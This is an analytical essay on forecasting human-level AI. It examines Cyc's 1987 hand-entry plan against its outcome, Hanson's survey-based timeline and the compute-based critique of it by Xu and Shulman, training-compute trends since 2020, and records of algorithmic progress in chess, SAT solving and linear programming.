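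The other reason came from two of Lenat's earlier programs, AM and Eurisko, which searched for new ideas in mathematics and other fields. AM began with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb, and its results surprised Lenat hundreds of times. Then its discoveries tapered off, as Eurisko's did later. Lenat concluded that what a program can learn depends on the knowledge it already has, and that these two had too little to keep making discoveries.

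He and Feigenbaum therefore drew a graph comparing how fast a system can acquire knowledge in three ways. Entering facts by hand goes at about the same speed however much the system knows. Learning from text is almost impossible for a program that knows nothing, but speeds up as the program knows more. Discovery by experiment also speeds up, though it stays slower than reading as long as somebody else already has the answer. Once the reading curve crosses the hand-entry curve, it is quicker to let the program read. They planned to enter knowledge by hand up to that point, then let the system read, and have it do its own research once it had read everything.

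The authors wrote, "Three decades, not three centuries? Yes!" They estimated that the system would need under a million frames, which are records that each hold what it knows about one concept. Writing them would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. The system might then spend another decade reading, after which it would have human-level breadth and depth of knowledge. The authors ranked their claims by confidence and put this timetable last, supported only by "suggestive evidence".

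The figure of a million came from three rough estimates:

- 30,000 encyclopedia articles at 30 frames each make 900,000.
- A Japanese dictionary project counted 200,000 words, with one frame for each in each of a few languages.
- Minsky supposed that people store four lasting memories an hour from birth to adulthood. Over the 200,000 hours to age 21, that makes 800,000.

The agreement among the three methods is encouraging, but all three count things that people can name. Lenat and Feigenbaum knew of two other methods, counting the connections in the brain and counting the points in a mental image, which both gave far larger numbers. They set these aside because nobody knew how the brain stores memories or whether mental images are what they seem. That was reasonable, but it meant their estimate of the task's size depended on the assumption that common sense consists of separate facts that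 a person could type.

### What forty years of entry produced

By 1990 Lenat's team had entered about a million assertions covering 50,000 concepts. It then moved to a more expressive logical language and had to enter much of the material again. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported that the project had taken 100 person-years and held about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-entered assertions. By 2001 it held 1.5 million assertions. Liu's 2025 obituary of the project, *Cyc*, puts the final figures at 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

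| | Forecast in 1987 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge entered by hand | Under 1 million frames | About 30 million assertions |
| Effort | About 200 person-years | About 2,000 person-years |
| Cost | $50 million | About $200 million |
| Time to the start of fast learning from text | About 10 years | Not reached in about 40 years |

Frames and assertions are different units, so the top row needs a conversion. In 1995 Cyc had about ten assertions for every concept. At that ratio a million frames would hold 10 million assertions, and Cyc ended with three times that many. Lenat and Feigenbaum also thought that 20–50% of the million frames would be enough. That is 2–5 million assertions, and Cyc ended with at least six times that many. The project fell short of its target only if a frame holds more than 30 assertions or if many of the later entries shouldn't count.

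The second point has some merit. Liu estimates that an assertion cost about $5 until 2010 and about 70 cents after 2015, and suspects that many of the cheaper ones were rules from customers' businesses, which are easier to formalise than common sense because someone has already written them down. But even if two-thirds of the 30 million assertions were business rules, the remaining 10 million would meet the target.

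The forecast of how fast people could enter knowledge by hand was therefore too optimistic. It implied 5,000 frames per person-year, or 50,000 assertions at the same ratio, and the real average was 15,000 assertions. Many large projects run over by a similar factor of three. The forecast of what would follow from this work failed altogether. Lenat's aim in 1995 was to "prime the pump" with a million axioms, after which the system would increasingly learn for itself. Cyc reached a million axioms, but it did not then learn for itself as he had forecast.

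By 2001 Lenat had a much larger target. He thought a typical person knows the equivalent of 100 million assertions, and hoped that internet volunteers would help Cyc get there by 2007. Cyc had reached 30% of this target by about 2022. Under the linear formula, 30% in 38 years implies another 89 years of work. Liu found that the number of assertions had doubled about every six years, and if that continued, the remaining 70% would take only about ten years. Both calculations fit the record, but neither predicts what Cyc could do with 100 million assertions, and Cyc had already passed Lenat's earlier threshold.

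### Why reading never took over

Part of the trouble was that Cyc needed faster reasoning as well as more facts. Lenat and Feigenbaum had proposed in 1987 that intelligent behaviour needs no sophisticated, undiscovered way of controlling a program's reasoning, since people already understood deduction and analogy well enough. But as Cyc's store of facts grew, its general reasoning method took longer to find the relevant ones. The team responded by writing specialised reasoning programs, each fast at one kind of problem. Lenat later recalled that Cyc had two in 1986, 20 in 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. The most general one was so slow that the team switched it off in 2010.

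Language was the other difficulty. Translating Cyc's logic into stiff but correct English was fairly easy. The reverse was much harder, and Cyc could never do it well enough to read ordinary text freely and store what it learned. People were supposed to enter the knowledge Cyc needed for reading by hand, but nobody knew how much it needed.

Cyc could answer questions by chaining assertions together, sometimes through many steps, and show its reasoning. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat spoke of the "doneness" of Cyc and said that most of what was left to add belonged to particular fields such as finance or cancer medicine. One customer, the Cleveland Clinic, wanted to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors would type a request in English, and the system would pick out suitable patients and explain why. Cyc's developers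 had to add medical knowledge and a new interface for this. The system sounds useful, but also much like an expert system of the 1980s. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* names the CIA and Goldman Sachs among the other organisations that turned to Cyc, for help with preventing terrorism and detecting insider trading.

Some researchers still value the project highly, although none of the three cited here claims that Cyc learned by reading. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years and later at Google, told Stanford Magazine that techniques rooted in it have touched most people's lives. Marcus (2023), in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, quotes an email in which Ken Forbus, an AI researcher at Northwestern University whose group has used Cyc's representations for decades, called Cyc the first demonstration that symbolic reasoning can scale to significant portions of common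 sense. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees with Lenat that AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge and calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment", but he never managed to use it for anything.

Liu finds no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc and partly blames the secrecy of Lenat's company, Cycorp, which kept the full system private and never entered it in public tests. This secrecy makes the conclusion less certain, because outsiders can't rule out abilities that nobody demonstrated. But a program that could teach itself from text would have been worth a lot of money well before 2020, so Cycorp would have had a strong reason to show it to customers.

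Language models later learned from text without any hand-written knowledge to start from. Lenat and Feigenbaum had considered and rejected a similar idea, listing "If only our neural net were big enough" among the things researchers wished were true but weren't. They were right that programs with little knowledge learn slowly, since a language model has to take in far more text than any person reads in a lifetime. But they underestimated how much text and computing power there would be to make up for it. Near the end of his life, Lenat proposed combining the two approaches, with a system like Cyc supplying common-sense reasoning to a language model.

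### Hanson's defence of Cyc and Yudkowsky's answer

Hanson admired Cyc, although his own estimate ran to centuries. He defended the project in "I Heart Cyc", a 2008 blog post from a debate about the future of AI that he, Yudkowsky and colleagues later published as a book. He thought Lenat had reasonably concluded from Eurisko that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and that people should therefore enter knowledge by hand until programs can ask questions and read for themselves. Hanson admitted that many of the project's choices were open to dispute, but he said no other collection of knowledge had its size and scope, and he expected serious AI projects to want to import it. He was defending Lenat's method and not his dates, and the method is compatible with a longer estimate because the necessary knowledge could take centuries to gather.

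Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, answered that Cyc contained hardly any knowledge. He suggested replacing every English name in a program with a meaningless label and seeing what the program can still do. A chess program plays the same moves even if the bishop is renamed in its code. In Cyc, `(isa Socrates Human)` might become `(isa G17 G52)`. The inference engine would still draw its conclusion about G17, but little in the program would connect G17 to a man in Athens rather than to something else, so on this view the knowledge was in the people reading the output.

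Hanson's side can partly reply that a label gets its meaning from its connections to other labels, and that Cyc kept adding connections. Language models make this reply more plausible than it looked in 2008. They too handle words as arbitrary numbers, and they learned to use them well from text alone, so meaningless labels can't have been the whole problem. But a language model is trained on millions of different sentences containing a common word, whereas Cyc in 1995 had about ten assertions for each concept. Cyc's growth to 30 million assertions didn't show that many more hand-written connections would be enough.

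## The case for counting computing power instead of years

Hanson measured the distance to human-level ability in years and Lenat measured it in assertions, but it could also be measured in computing power. In July 2021 Mark Xu published a post, based on interviews with the AI forecaster Carl Shulman, about what Hanson's estimate implies if computers keep improving as fast as they did in the twenty years his respondents were looking back on. The computing power available for AI research grew about a thousandfold in that time. At that rate, it would become so large after a few centuries that Xu and Shulman thought Hanson's estimate had to be wrong. They sent Hanson a draft but got no response.

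### Savings that grow by a tenth each year

The post opens with a savings account. One dollar that grows by 10% a year becomes $1 billion after about 217 years and $10 billion after about 241. If each tenth of the $10 billion took as long as the first, the total would take 2,174 years. That is about nine times the actual time, because the last 90% of the money arrives in the last 24 years.

The error remains if we ask only about the last twenty years, as Hanson did. Twenty years before reaching $1 billion, the saver had about $149 million. Those twenty years covered 8.6% of the distance from $149 million to $10 billion, which is within the 5–10% that Hanson heard most often. The formula n/f − n then gives another 211 years, but the saver needs only 24.

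Linear extrapolation works here if we count tenfold increases instead of dollars. Getting from $1 to $10 billion takes ten of them, at about 24 years each. By this measure, the saver is a tenth of the way at $10 and nine-tenths of the way at $1 billion.

Nobody knows which kind of measure a researcher has in mind when answering "5%". A saver who thinks in dollars would notice a huge acceleration, since he covered only about 1.3% of the distance in the twenty years before the last twenty. But the veterans Hanson, Mitchell and Shanahan reported no acceleration in 2012. AI may still have been growing like compound interest, since growth is hard to see while the amounts are small, but the veterans' answers don't support the idea.

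### From 372 years to 10^76 operations

Xu and Shulman applied the same thinking to the 372 years that AI Impacts calculated from Hanson's survey. They measured computing in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of the kind computers do with decimal numbers. The calculation goes like this:

1. The price of computing had been falling tenfold every 7.7 years. At that rate, after 372 years a dollar would buy about 10^48 times as much (a 1 followed by 48 zeros).
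2. The world economy had been growing by about 3.5% a year. If spending on the largest training run keeps pace with the economy, it grows by a factor of about 10^5.
3. Together these make 10^53 times as much computing available for one training run.
4. GPT-3, which they took as the state of the art, needed about 10^23 FLOP. The largest training run 372 years later would therefore use about 10^76 FLOP.

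Over twenty years, the same two trends multiply computing by nearly 800, so the figure of a thousand is about right. Hanson himself once wrote that computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, which is also a thousandfold every two decades. Xu and Shulman left out the rising share of the economy that goes to AI, which would have made their total larger. The computing used in the largest deep-learning models had grown tenfold annually for several years.

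They then compared 10^76 FLOP with the computation that evolution needed to produce human intelligence. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a report on forecasting AI from biology, roughly estimated this amount. She assumed that our average ancestor was a tiny animal with about as much nervous activity as a roundworm, and that about 10^21 of them were alive at any time. Together they would have performed about 10^25 FLOP a second for a billion years, a total of roughly 3 × 10^41 FLOP. The extrapolated training run is more than 10^34 times as large.

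They also compared the energy needed for a training run of 10^76 FLOP with all the solar energy that has ever reached Earth. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat. Earth has received roughly 2 × 10^34 joules of sunlight over its history, enough to erase about 10^55 bits. Even if each FLOP erased only one bit, the training run would need about 10^21 times that much energy.

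### What has to give

Evolution produced human intelligence without planning. Engineers can plan, so it is hard to believe that they would need 10^34 times as much computing power as evolution did. Xu and Shulman therefore rejected the 372-year estimate.

The comparison with evolution has two weak points. The first is that we could only find ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so we can't infer from our existence how often it failed to evolve elsewhere. Xu and Shulman thought this hid little extra difficulty, partly because of when the steps of evolution happened and partly because some traits evolved more than once. The second is that Cotra's figure covers only nervous systems. Anyone repeating evolution on a computer would also have to simulate a world for the animals to live in, or find a substitute. Both points could raise the figure a great deal, but it is far below 10^76.

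If the forecast is wrong, we still have to explain the veterans' answers. Xu and Shulman accepted that researchers might honestly report 5%, but they did not accept that every further thousandfold increase in computing power would bring another 5%. They expected progress to be "end-loaded", with most of the progress people recognise coming in the last few multiplications of computing power.

The evidence comes from comparing chimpanzees with humans. A human brain is less than ten times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet people would probably rate a machine with a chimpanzee's abilities far below 90% of human level. Chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of the time that evolution took to produce humans, and after more than 90% of the growth in brain size. An experienced observer who judged evolution by its results would have reported very little progress until almost the end. This is one example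 from biology, and chimpanzees may lack something other than brain tissue, but it shows that a small increase in an input can come with a large change in ability.

Progress can't be simply proportional to computing either. If it were, and AI had come 5% of the way by 2012, covering the whole distance would take only twenty times as much computing. At a growth rate of a thousandfold every twenty years, that much would have been available by about 2021, when machines were still far from human level at many tasks. Reaching human level would take centuries if each thousandfold increase brought equal progress, but less than a decade if progress were proportional to computing. Xu and Shulman's position lies between the two, but their argument doesn't establish where.

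### If computing was not the bottleneck

Perhaps the veterans' fields didn't need faster computers. A copy of MYCIN on a machine a thousand times faster would give the same advice sooner, but it would still have no concept of death. If progress from 1992 to 2012 depended on people having ideas and writing them into code, the growth in computing only coincided with it, and there would be no reason to extend that growth for 372 years and object to the result. AI might need centuries more thought, on computers not much faster than today's.

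Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI, remembers the end of that period similarly. Willison (2024) quotes him as saying that around 2011 progress felt limited mainly by algorithms, and that he wasn't sure what he would have done with a computer ten times bigger. He knew what to do with one after the GPT-3 paper, which he said showed a system that became better at many practical tasks if you only trained a bigger one.

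Karpathy's account supports Hanson on past progress but weakens his case about the future. If ideas were the constraint during the veterans' twenty years, the thousandfold growth in computing doesn't show how much computing their 5% required, and the figure of 10^76 loses its basis. But if researchers can now turn computing directly into ability, AI has left the regime the veterans described, and Hanson himself said that past experience isn't relevant once the regime changes.

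Shulman also doubts that computing mattered so little before. In a later discussion he pointed out that computing had grown by many factors of ten, while the amount of human work on AI and its supporting software had grown by only a few. Faster computers also let people who write programs by hand run more experiments and use methods that were once too slow. Better algorithms clearly contributed too. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* estimates, with low confidence, that they contributed 50–100% as much as hardware. But some of that contribution may also depend on hardware, if people could find or use the better algorithms only on faster machines.

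### Hanson's economic doublings

Hanson himself suggested that algorithms improve because hardware does, so he is poorly placed to argue that computing was a coincidence. He had noticed that algorithms and hardware improved at roughly comparable rates, which seemed odd to him because huge companies make chips through close coordination, while many small groups of specialists write algorithms and copy one another. The best explanation seemed to be that people always have plenty of decent ideas for algorithms but can't explore most of them until computers are fast enough. He later added that people may also know of better algorithms that don't work on small machines. If he is right, a slowdown in hardware will slow algorithms down by a comparable amount.

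Hanson also counted in economic doublings rather than years. Some readers of *The Age of Em* objected that usual AI would reach human level within hours of the first ems, which would make the em era too short to study. He replied that the world economy doubles about every fifteen years, so three centuries, the middle of his range for a typical subfield, contain twenty doublings. If ems arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain, and an em economy that doubles every month will complete them in ten months.

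In this calculation AI has as far to go as before, but the wait shrinks from 150 years to ten months. This is because Hanson thought that economies grow mainly through innovation, so a year matters only for the innovation that normally happens in it. Xu and Shulman quoted the passage as a sign that Hanson's forecast is really about growth in inputs, and that he may accept the enormous requirements that follow.

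They were right about the first part, but the second doesn't follow. Twenty doublings make an economy about a million times larger, far short of 10^53 times as much computing. Computing became nearly a hundred times cheaper during each past fifteen-year doubling, but future doublings may not bring as much. Hanson expected hardware to improve more slowly in the coming decades, relative to other kinds of innovation. He also thought that perhaps half of an em economy's growth would come from making more ems, in which case the ten remaining steps of innovation would take twenty doublings instead of ten.

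Hanson concedes that calendar time is only a proxy for something else and that hardware drives part of AI progress, but not that progress is concentrated near the end. In his calculation, each doubling of the economy, early or late, brings AI about a twentieth of the way to human level in a typical subfield. Xu and Shulman attack the assumption that progress is steady, which Hanson still makes when he counts doublings instead of years.

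### If the growth in computing has to stop

Xu and Shulman knew that computing can't keep getting cheaper at the old rate for 372 years. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chips could do about a hundred times more operations per joule with the current kind of technology, and about a million times more if they approached Landauer's limit. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could go further. These estimates are per joule rather than per dollar, but electricity costs money, and cheap power couldn't make up the difference between a millionfold gain and a 10^48-fold one.

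Someone who trusts the veterans could answer that this makes human-level AI even more distant. Suppose each thousandfold increase in computing is worth 5% of the distance. The final millionfold improvement in chips would be worth 10%. After that, only spending could grow, and at 3.5% a year, spending would take about 200 years to grow a thousandfold. The remaining 85% would take another 3,400 years.

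This answer is consistent, and physical limits are a good reason not to assume that past growth will continue. But the figure of 3,400 years depends on the same assumption as the figure of 372, that each thousandfold increase in computing power brings the same amount of progress. If evolution is any guide to how much computing is enough, that assumption fails well below 10^76 FLOP, and the limits on chips matter only if they stop growth before computing power reaches the amount AI needs.

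### Shorter forecasts come out better

The objection is weaker for shorter forecasts. The table applies Xu and Shulman's two trends to several forecasts from earlier in the debate. The first two results are theirs, and the other two follow from the same arithmetic.

| Forecast | Years from about 2020 | Largest training run at the end (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Median from Hanson's survey | 372 | 10^76 |
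| 2016 survey, researchers with at least 20 years in their subfield | 142 | 10^43 |
| Hanson's later median date of about 2150 | 130 | 10^42 |
| 2016 survey, all respondents | 36 | 10^28 |

The 142 years come from the people in a larger survey who were most like Hanson's veterans. Xu and Shulman called the resulting 10^43 FLOP "more arguable but still extremely high". It is about thirty times Cotra's figure for evolution, so accepting it means believing that deliberate design requires no less computing than evolution did. It would also mean that machines improve with extra computing much more slowly than deep learning had so far. Both seem unlikely, but neither is absurd the way 10^76 is. Cotra's estimate relies partly on guesses about how many worms were alive hundreds of millions of years ago, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of thirty.

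Hanson's date of about 2150 is in the same position. Xu and Shulman's argument therefore refutes the 372-year figure but not his later forecast, which is still improbable. The lower end of his older range, two centuries including the twenty years already past, implies about 10^49 FLOP, which is much harder to defend.

The forecasts of three or four decades may instead be too short, unless progress becomes easier near the end, as Xu and Shulman expected. Their respondents had recently seen the computing used for the largest models grow tenfold a year, mostly because companies were spending more. Thirty more years of that growth would multiply computing by 10^30, which no economy could pay for.

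### Years and computing since 2020

The computing used to train AI has since grown much faster than the old trends. Training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took almost 10^27 operations, according to an estimate in Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), although OpenAI hasn't published a figure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that computing for training frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. More of this growth came from spending than from better chips, since training costs rose 3.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar has risen about 50% a year since 2023.

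At a thousandfold every twenty years, 10,000-fold growth in computing would have taken about 27 years, but AI got it in about six. A forecaster who counts computing instead of years would therefore treat those six years as more than a quarter of a century of growth in the field's main input. If a thousandfold increase covers 5% of the distance to broad human-level ability, the period since 2020 has added nearly 7%. Anyone who thinks AI has come further than that since GPT-3 has a reason to doubt that equal multiplications of computing bring equal progress, at least for learned systems.

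How much progress there has been still depends on how it is measured. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compares the computing power used to train language models with the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. It finds that tenfold more computing goes with tasks roughly five times as long. At that ratio, a 10,000-fold increase in computing lengthens the tasks about 600-fold. That is four equal steps if each fivefold lengthening counts as one step, but about 80% of the gain in hours comes in the last step.

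The two ways of forecasting differ most when growth in computing power speeds up or slows down. *Trends in AI* projects that the current growth will continue through 2030, but Epoch AI also gives a reason it might not. The leading laboratories have been increasing their computing power faster than the world as a whole, partly by taking a larger share of the total. Once they have most of the world's AI chips, their growth will depend on how fast total chip production grows, and yearly investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion.

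*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how much slower growth in computing power would delay AI progress, using OpenAI's spending on computing from 2018 to 2025 and the company's projections to 2030. A trend based on dates alone has AI completing month-long tasks with a 50% success rate by 2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power moves this to 2033, and the delays are longer for more demanding milestones. Counting computing power instead of years can therefore make a forecast later as well as earlier, though the paper calls its slowdown scenario mainly illustrative.

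Shulman has suggested spreading the chance of human-level AI fairly evenly over each tenfold increase in computing, up to some point short of what evolution used. Suppose, for simplicity, that the range runs from 10^27 FLOP all the way to 10^41. Each of the fourteen tenfold steps then gets about a 7% chance. While computing grows fivefold a year, it covers about 0.7 of a step annually, so the chance is about 5% a year. If growth fell back to a thousandfold every twenty years, the chance would drop to about 1% a year, only about twice the 0.5% that Hanson derived from an average wait of two hundred years.

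## Has progress in hand-written software been steady?

Forecasting in years only works if the software itself has improved steadily, and Hanson's veterans could offer only impressions of whether it had. For a few kinds of hand-written software, there is better evidence. Researchers have timed old and new programs on the same problems and held regular competitions, and chess results go back more than sixty years. Some of these records show nearly linear improvement, while others are flat for decades except for a single huge jump.

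### Grace's six fields

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected such records for six fields where improvement is easy to measure. MIRI (2013), the research institute that published her report, described algorithmic progress as better performance on a fixed amount of hardware. Grace gathered competition results, rating lists and published comparisons rather than running programs herself. Where she had only the total gain, she subtracted a rough estimate of how much came from faster machines.

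| Field | What improved | Pace | Part played by hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (can a logical formula be true?) | Time to solve a problem | About 10% less each year | Almost none, as the machines barely changed |
| Game playing | Strength at chess and Go | About 50 rating points a year at chess, one handicap stone a year at Go | About half |
| Factoring | Length of the largest number split into its factors | 5.5 digits a year | Unclear |
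| Physics simulation | Effective speed | Exponential growth | About half |
| Operations research (planning and scheduling) | Speed on some planning problems | Doubled each year | None, on the same machine |
| Machine learning | Percentage of correct answers | Steeply diminishing gains | Not separated |

Grace estimated that the gains from algorithms in these fields were 50–100% as large as the gains from hardware. Chess, Go and factoring improved by fairly consistent amounts every few years. Progress in satisfiability was less regular. On practical and handcrafted problems, the best solving times fell by 13% a year between the 2007 and 2009 competitions, then by 36% a year up to 2011.

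Progress on individual problems was far more erratic. João Marques-Silva, a researcher in the field, recorded solving times for several. One took about 1,800 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a 16,000-fold improvement in two years. Another was still unsolved at the 3,000-second time limit in 1994, 1996, 1998 and 2001. Grace notes that he chose his problems to illustrate fast progress, and she trusts competitions more because the organisers pick the problems before anyone knows how the programs will do.

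Progress can also look steady because people are putting in more effort. The largest number anyone had factored grew at a nearly constant pace, from about 20 digits in the 1970s to more than 220. But the computer time people used for each record attempt grew about 10,000-fold after 1990, so the steady pace partly reflects their willingness to wait longer and use more machines.

### Half of all algorithms hardly improve

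The best-known gains are in linear programming. A linear program is a problem, such as finding the cheapest production plan, in which the cost and all the limits are weighted sums of the quantities to be chosen. In a mixed integer program, some of those quantities, such as the number of lorries to buy, must be whole numbers. This makes the problem much harder.

Robert Bixby, a specialist in such programs, gave figures for both in a 2010 lecture that Grace cites. For one type of linear programming, better algorithms brought a 3,300-fold speedup in the years before 2004 and better machines another 1,600-fold, for a combined speedup of about five million. After 2004 the algorithms improved very little. Bixby also reported a test of the versions of CPLEX, a mixed integer solver, released from 1991 to 2007. On 1,852 practical problems, apparently all run on one machine, the solver's speed roughly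 doubled each year.

Hanson quotes an even larger figure in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, from a report that a single production-planning task became 43 million times faster in 15 years. Processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms a factor of 43,000. Grace thinks this example was very likely chosen because its speedup was so large.

The US President's science advisers wrote in 2010 that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from processors in many areas. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, object that the advisers had data only on linear solvers. To get a fairer sample, they went through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and found 113 algorithm families. A family consists of all the methods that solve the same problem exactly, such as the ways to sort a list by comparing its items. For each family, Sherry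 and Thompson worked out how the worst-case number of steps grows with the size of the problem, and how much each new method reduced it.

Nearly half of the algorithm families showed little or no improvement, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because somebody found a way to avoid explosive growth in the number of steps. On problems of ordinary size, the typical family improved more slowly than hardware, by 6% a year for a thousand items and 15% for a million.

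These averages don't describe any actual year, because algorithms improve in rare, large jumps. For example, the obvious way to build an optimal binary search tree (a structure for looking things up quickly) takes exponentially many steps. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to the cube of the number of items. In the same year Hu and Tucker brought it close to the number of items, and no one has found a faster exact method since. A researcher reviewing the previous twenty years of progress on this problem would have found large gains in 1980 and none in 2000.

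Progress across the families also slowed. In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the families then known, and the share fell in later decades. Perhaps the easy discoveries had been made, the best possible method was already in use, or researchers had moved to approximate methods, which the study leaves out. That omission makes it a poor sample of AI, where few problems have provably best answers. But the study is still good evidence against assuming that hand-written procedures in general improve at a steady rate.

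### Sixty years of chess

Among the fields with long records, chess shows the most regular progress. Players and programs have Elo ratings based on their results against one another. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% of the available points, and one rated 200 points above about 76%. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes fairly regular progress since Alan Turing published the first program that could play a full game in 1951.

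*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) tracks the ratings of the leading chess programs from 1957 to 2019, based on games against people until 2006 and games between programs afterwards. The ratings rose from a novice's level to 3,547, gaining 37.6 points a year, or almost 400 a decade. Grace's sources give gains of 400 to 500 points a decade for various periods since 1960.

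But progress looks less steady over shorter periods. Nearly all of the progress between 2006 and 2013 came in one jump in 2008, when the chess program Deep Rybka 3 took the lead. The Swedish Chess Computer Association's list shows an even bigger jump at that time, but some of it came from the association's move to faster computers.

It is hard to say how much hardware contributed over the long run. The 2022 study found that computing power explains 88% of the variation in strength. However, computing power and programming skill both rose throughout the period, so the correlation would be high even if better programming had produced much of the gain. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, expected 200 points from each tenfold increase in speed. The programs in the 2022 study used about 10^8 times more computing by the end, which by that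 estimate would add 1,600 points, or roughly 70% of their total gain.

Experiments suggest that faster hardware accounts for a smaller share of the progress in computer chess. A forum user called hippke, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, tested versions of Stockfish, a leading free program, from 2013 and 2021. Good home computers had become about eight times faster between those years, and the extra speed closed half of the 379-point gap between the two versions on a public rating list. Then hippke ran Rebel 6, a strong program of the mid-1990s, against Stockfish 13 on a modern machine. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest. The modern machine had raised Rebel's rating by about 274 points, which is 23% of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on its original hardware and Stockfish on the new machine.

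But the split between software and hardware depends on which we replace first. hippke, in *Measuring hardware overhang*, had earlier estimated that a recent Stockfish would match Deep Blue on a home computer from 1994. That means a rating of about 2,800–2,900, against 2,415 for Rebel on a similar machine. If we replace the software first, it accounts for 400–500 of the 1,215 points, and the faster hardware accounts for the other 60% or so. The comparison is rough because it mixes versions and rating lists, but it shows that much of the gain came from new software and new hardware together, and assigning all of that part to either one is arbitrary.

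### The neural network in Stockfish

For most of this history, people wrote the evaluation, the formula that scores a position, by hand. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) says that this made the designers' combined mastery of chess the limiting factor. In the late 2010s, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned to judge positions by playing against itself, beat Stockfish. Stockfish's developers later kept its hand-written search through possible moves but replaced the evaluation with a small neural network whose output a computer can update quickly after each move. Programmers had introduced this kind of network in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

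*PAWN* (2026) correctly dates the change to 2020 but attributes it to Stockfish 10, when the version was almost certainly Stockfish 12. That means the Stockfish 13 in hippke's experiments already used the network, so some of the improvement that hippke credits to algorithms came from learning rather than better hand-written rules.

The change of method barely shows in the long-run pace of progress. *PAWN* gives ratings of 2,747 for the original Stockfish, from 2008, and 3,692 for Stockfish 18, a gain of about 50 points a year. Grace's record of purely hand-written programs shows the same rate. Two ratings can't show whether progress was uneven in between, but they do show that a steady trend is compatible with a change of method. A forecaster who saw only the trend would have no reason to suspect that developers had abandoned the old way of writing evaluations.

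### What a steady rating leaves out

*On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) explains why chess programs' ratings rise steadily even though computers become exponentially faster. The number of possible continuations also grows exponentially with each move ahead. A constant yearly percentage gain in speed therefore lets a program look roughly the same amount further ahead each year, and its rating rises linearly.

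The same chess programs made steady progress as measured by their ratings, but accelerating progress as measured by the number of positions they examined. Grace notes that progress that is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by another. For example, she says progress in machine translation seemed to be slowing when people measured percentage accuracy. But gaining a percentage point when a system is already 90% accurate probably adds more to its usefulness than gaining one at 30%.

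Neither chess measure shows what share of the distance to human-level ability machines have covered. Up to 1997, each gain in rating brought machines closer to the best human player. The best programs have gained hundreds of points since then, but they had already closed that gap. The same applies to satisfiability, a basic form of constraint satisfaction. Two of Hanson's respondents said that programs had reached human level at constraint satisfaction two decades earlier, yet the solvers kept getting faster. A forecast of broad ability should not treat those later speedups in themselves as progress toward human level.

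Chess ratings also don't measure breadth, since a program can gain 400 points a decade for sixty years and still only play chess. Speed might help with other tasks indirectly, by making a planning or language program practical, but the rating doesn't measure this. Grace expected easily measured skills to improve faster than the ones people care about, partly because programmers work to raise the measured scores. Speech recognition, for instance, could become very accurate under test conditions well before it worked in most places people want to use it.

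### Does better hardware produce better software?

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson used Grace's data to support his view that better hardware leads to better algorithms, because the two had improved at rates he called "surprisingly close".

He had considered other explanations. Hardware and algorithms are both digital technologies, which people can analyse with unusual rigour, and designers of both use software tools. Better algorithms might even make better chips possible. He preferred the view that hardware came first, since it fitted what he had heard about how people design algorithms.

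Peter McCluskey replied in *AGI Timelines* that Grace doesn't discuss whether hardware enables software. He wrote that her data fit equally well with some underlying factor that drives both. He put the chance that Hanson was right at less than 50%. McCluskey didn't name a factor, but growing demand is an obvious candidate, since a company that earns more from faster computing can pay both chip designers and programmers.

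Hanson wanted to explain why algorithms and hardware improve at similar rates, but Sherry and Thompson's study of 113 algorithm families found that they mostly don't. Nearly half of the families barely improved, and a seventh improved much faster than hardware. The similar rates in Grace's report may partly reflect which fields keep good records. Sherry and Thompson also found that improvements became rarer after the 1970s, although chips kept getting faster for decades. This shows that better hardware isn't enough to keep algorithms improving, though it doesn't rule out a link in AI.

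Hanson proposed a way to test whether better hardware drives progress in algorithms. Chips had stopped getting much faster at running steps one after another, while parallel computers were still improving quickly. If hardware drives progress, then progress should slow for step-by-step algorithms but not for parallel ones. Neither Grace nor Sherry and Thompson separate the two kinds, so their figures aren't enough to run this test.

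Chess allows a different test. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* suggests comparing an old and a new program twice, once with the amount of computing the old one was built for and once with the amount the new one was built for. If programmers had mainly been adapting to bigger machines, the new program's advantage would be much larger in the second comparison. hippke's results come close to this design. The 2013 version of Stockfish needed about 32 times more computing to match the 2021 version, and the 2021 version remained competitive with the old one when given about 30 times less. These numbers are nearly equal, so the newer program wasn't better only on large machines. But the second figure comes from only ten games, and faster computers may have helped programmers find and check their improvements.

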